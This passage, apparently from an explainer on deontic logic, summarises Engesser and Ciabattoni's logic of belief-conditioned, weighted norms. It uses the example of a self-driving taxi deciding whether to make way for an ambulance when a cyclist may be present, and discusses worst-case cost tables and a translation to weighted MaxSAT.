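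They prove that within this fragment, Op behaves like an ordinary propositional letter, so any program that can reason in propositional logic can reason in the fragment. Ross's paradox does not arise because the fragment cannot express "it is obligatory to mail the letter or burn it". An act can also be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. But the fragment also excludes the depot's rule, O(r ∨ p), and neither K nor D is available to derive further duties.

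Engesser and Ciabattoni then add conditional norms. For example, O(r | e) can mean that a taxi must move to the right (r) if an emergency vehicle is approaching (e). From O(r | e) and e, one can infer Or, so a taxi with an ambulance approaching from behind has a duty to move right.

A rule's conditions can refer to an agent's beliefs. The city could forbid a taxi to move right if the taxi believes there is a cyclist on its right, or if the taxi considers that possible. A taxi whose view is blocked may move right under the first rule but not under the second. The English sentence "Do not move right if there may be a cyclist" expresses the second rule well enough, but the logic adds a way to work out what follows from it. If the taxi considers a cyclist possible, the second rule forbids it to move right. It does not follow that the taxi believes moving right is forbidden, because it may not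 know the rule.

When norms conflict, the taxi should choose the decision with the lowest total cost. Engesser and Ciabattoni give each norm a weight, which is the cost of violating it. In their example, failing to make way for the emergency vehicle costs 1 and moving right when there is a cyclist costs 2. The taxi does not know whether there is one:

| Decision | Cost if there is a cyclist | Cost if there is none | Worst case |
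|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The method assumes the worst case, so a taxi that cannot rule out a cyclist stays where it is. If there is no cyclist, this is the wrong decision, though it was right given what the taxi believed. The method ignores probabilities, so a one-in-a-million chance of a cyclist has the same effect as an even chance.

The result also depends on how the norms are divided, as it did with the fence and the dog in input/output logic. Suppose the city has separate norms about making way for ambulances, for vehicles with sirens and for vehicles with flashing lights, each with a weight of 1. An ambulance with its siren and lights on triggers all three, so staying now violates norms with a total weight of 3. The taxi moves right, even though it may hit a cyclist. Engesser and Ciabattoni note that designers have to choose the weights carefully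 when norms interact.

Finally, they show that the best decision from the taxi's point of view is also the best decision given the facts if the taxi's beliefs are true, it has beliefs about which norms are in force, and every condition refers only to its beliefs. When the last two conditions hold, the choice can also be translated into a standard optimisation problem called weighted MaxSAT, in which some formulas must be true and others add a penalty if they are false. Existing programs can search for the solution with the lowest total penalty. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation. Their worked examples involve two norms and one decision, and they compare their logic with others only in words.

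Rewriting the conditions also changes what the city requires. In the new version, the taxi has a duty to move right only if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and does not consider a cyclist possible. A taxi that stays put because it cannot see would have violated the original norm, but it does not violate the new one. If its camera is broken and it can never rule out a cyclist, it never has to make way for an ambulance. The language cannot express a duty to have a belief, but it can express a duty to perform an action, such as checking the camera. The city would have to add that norm itself.
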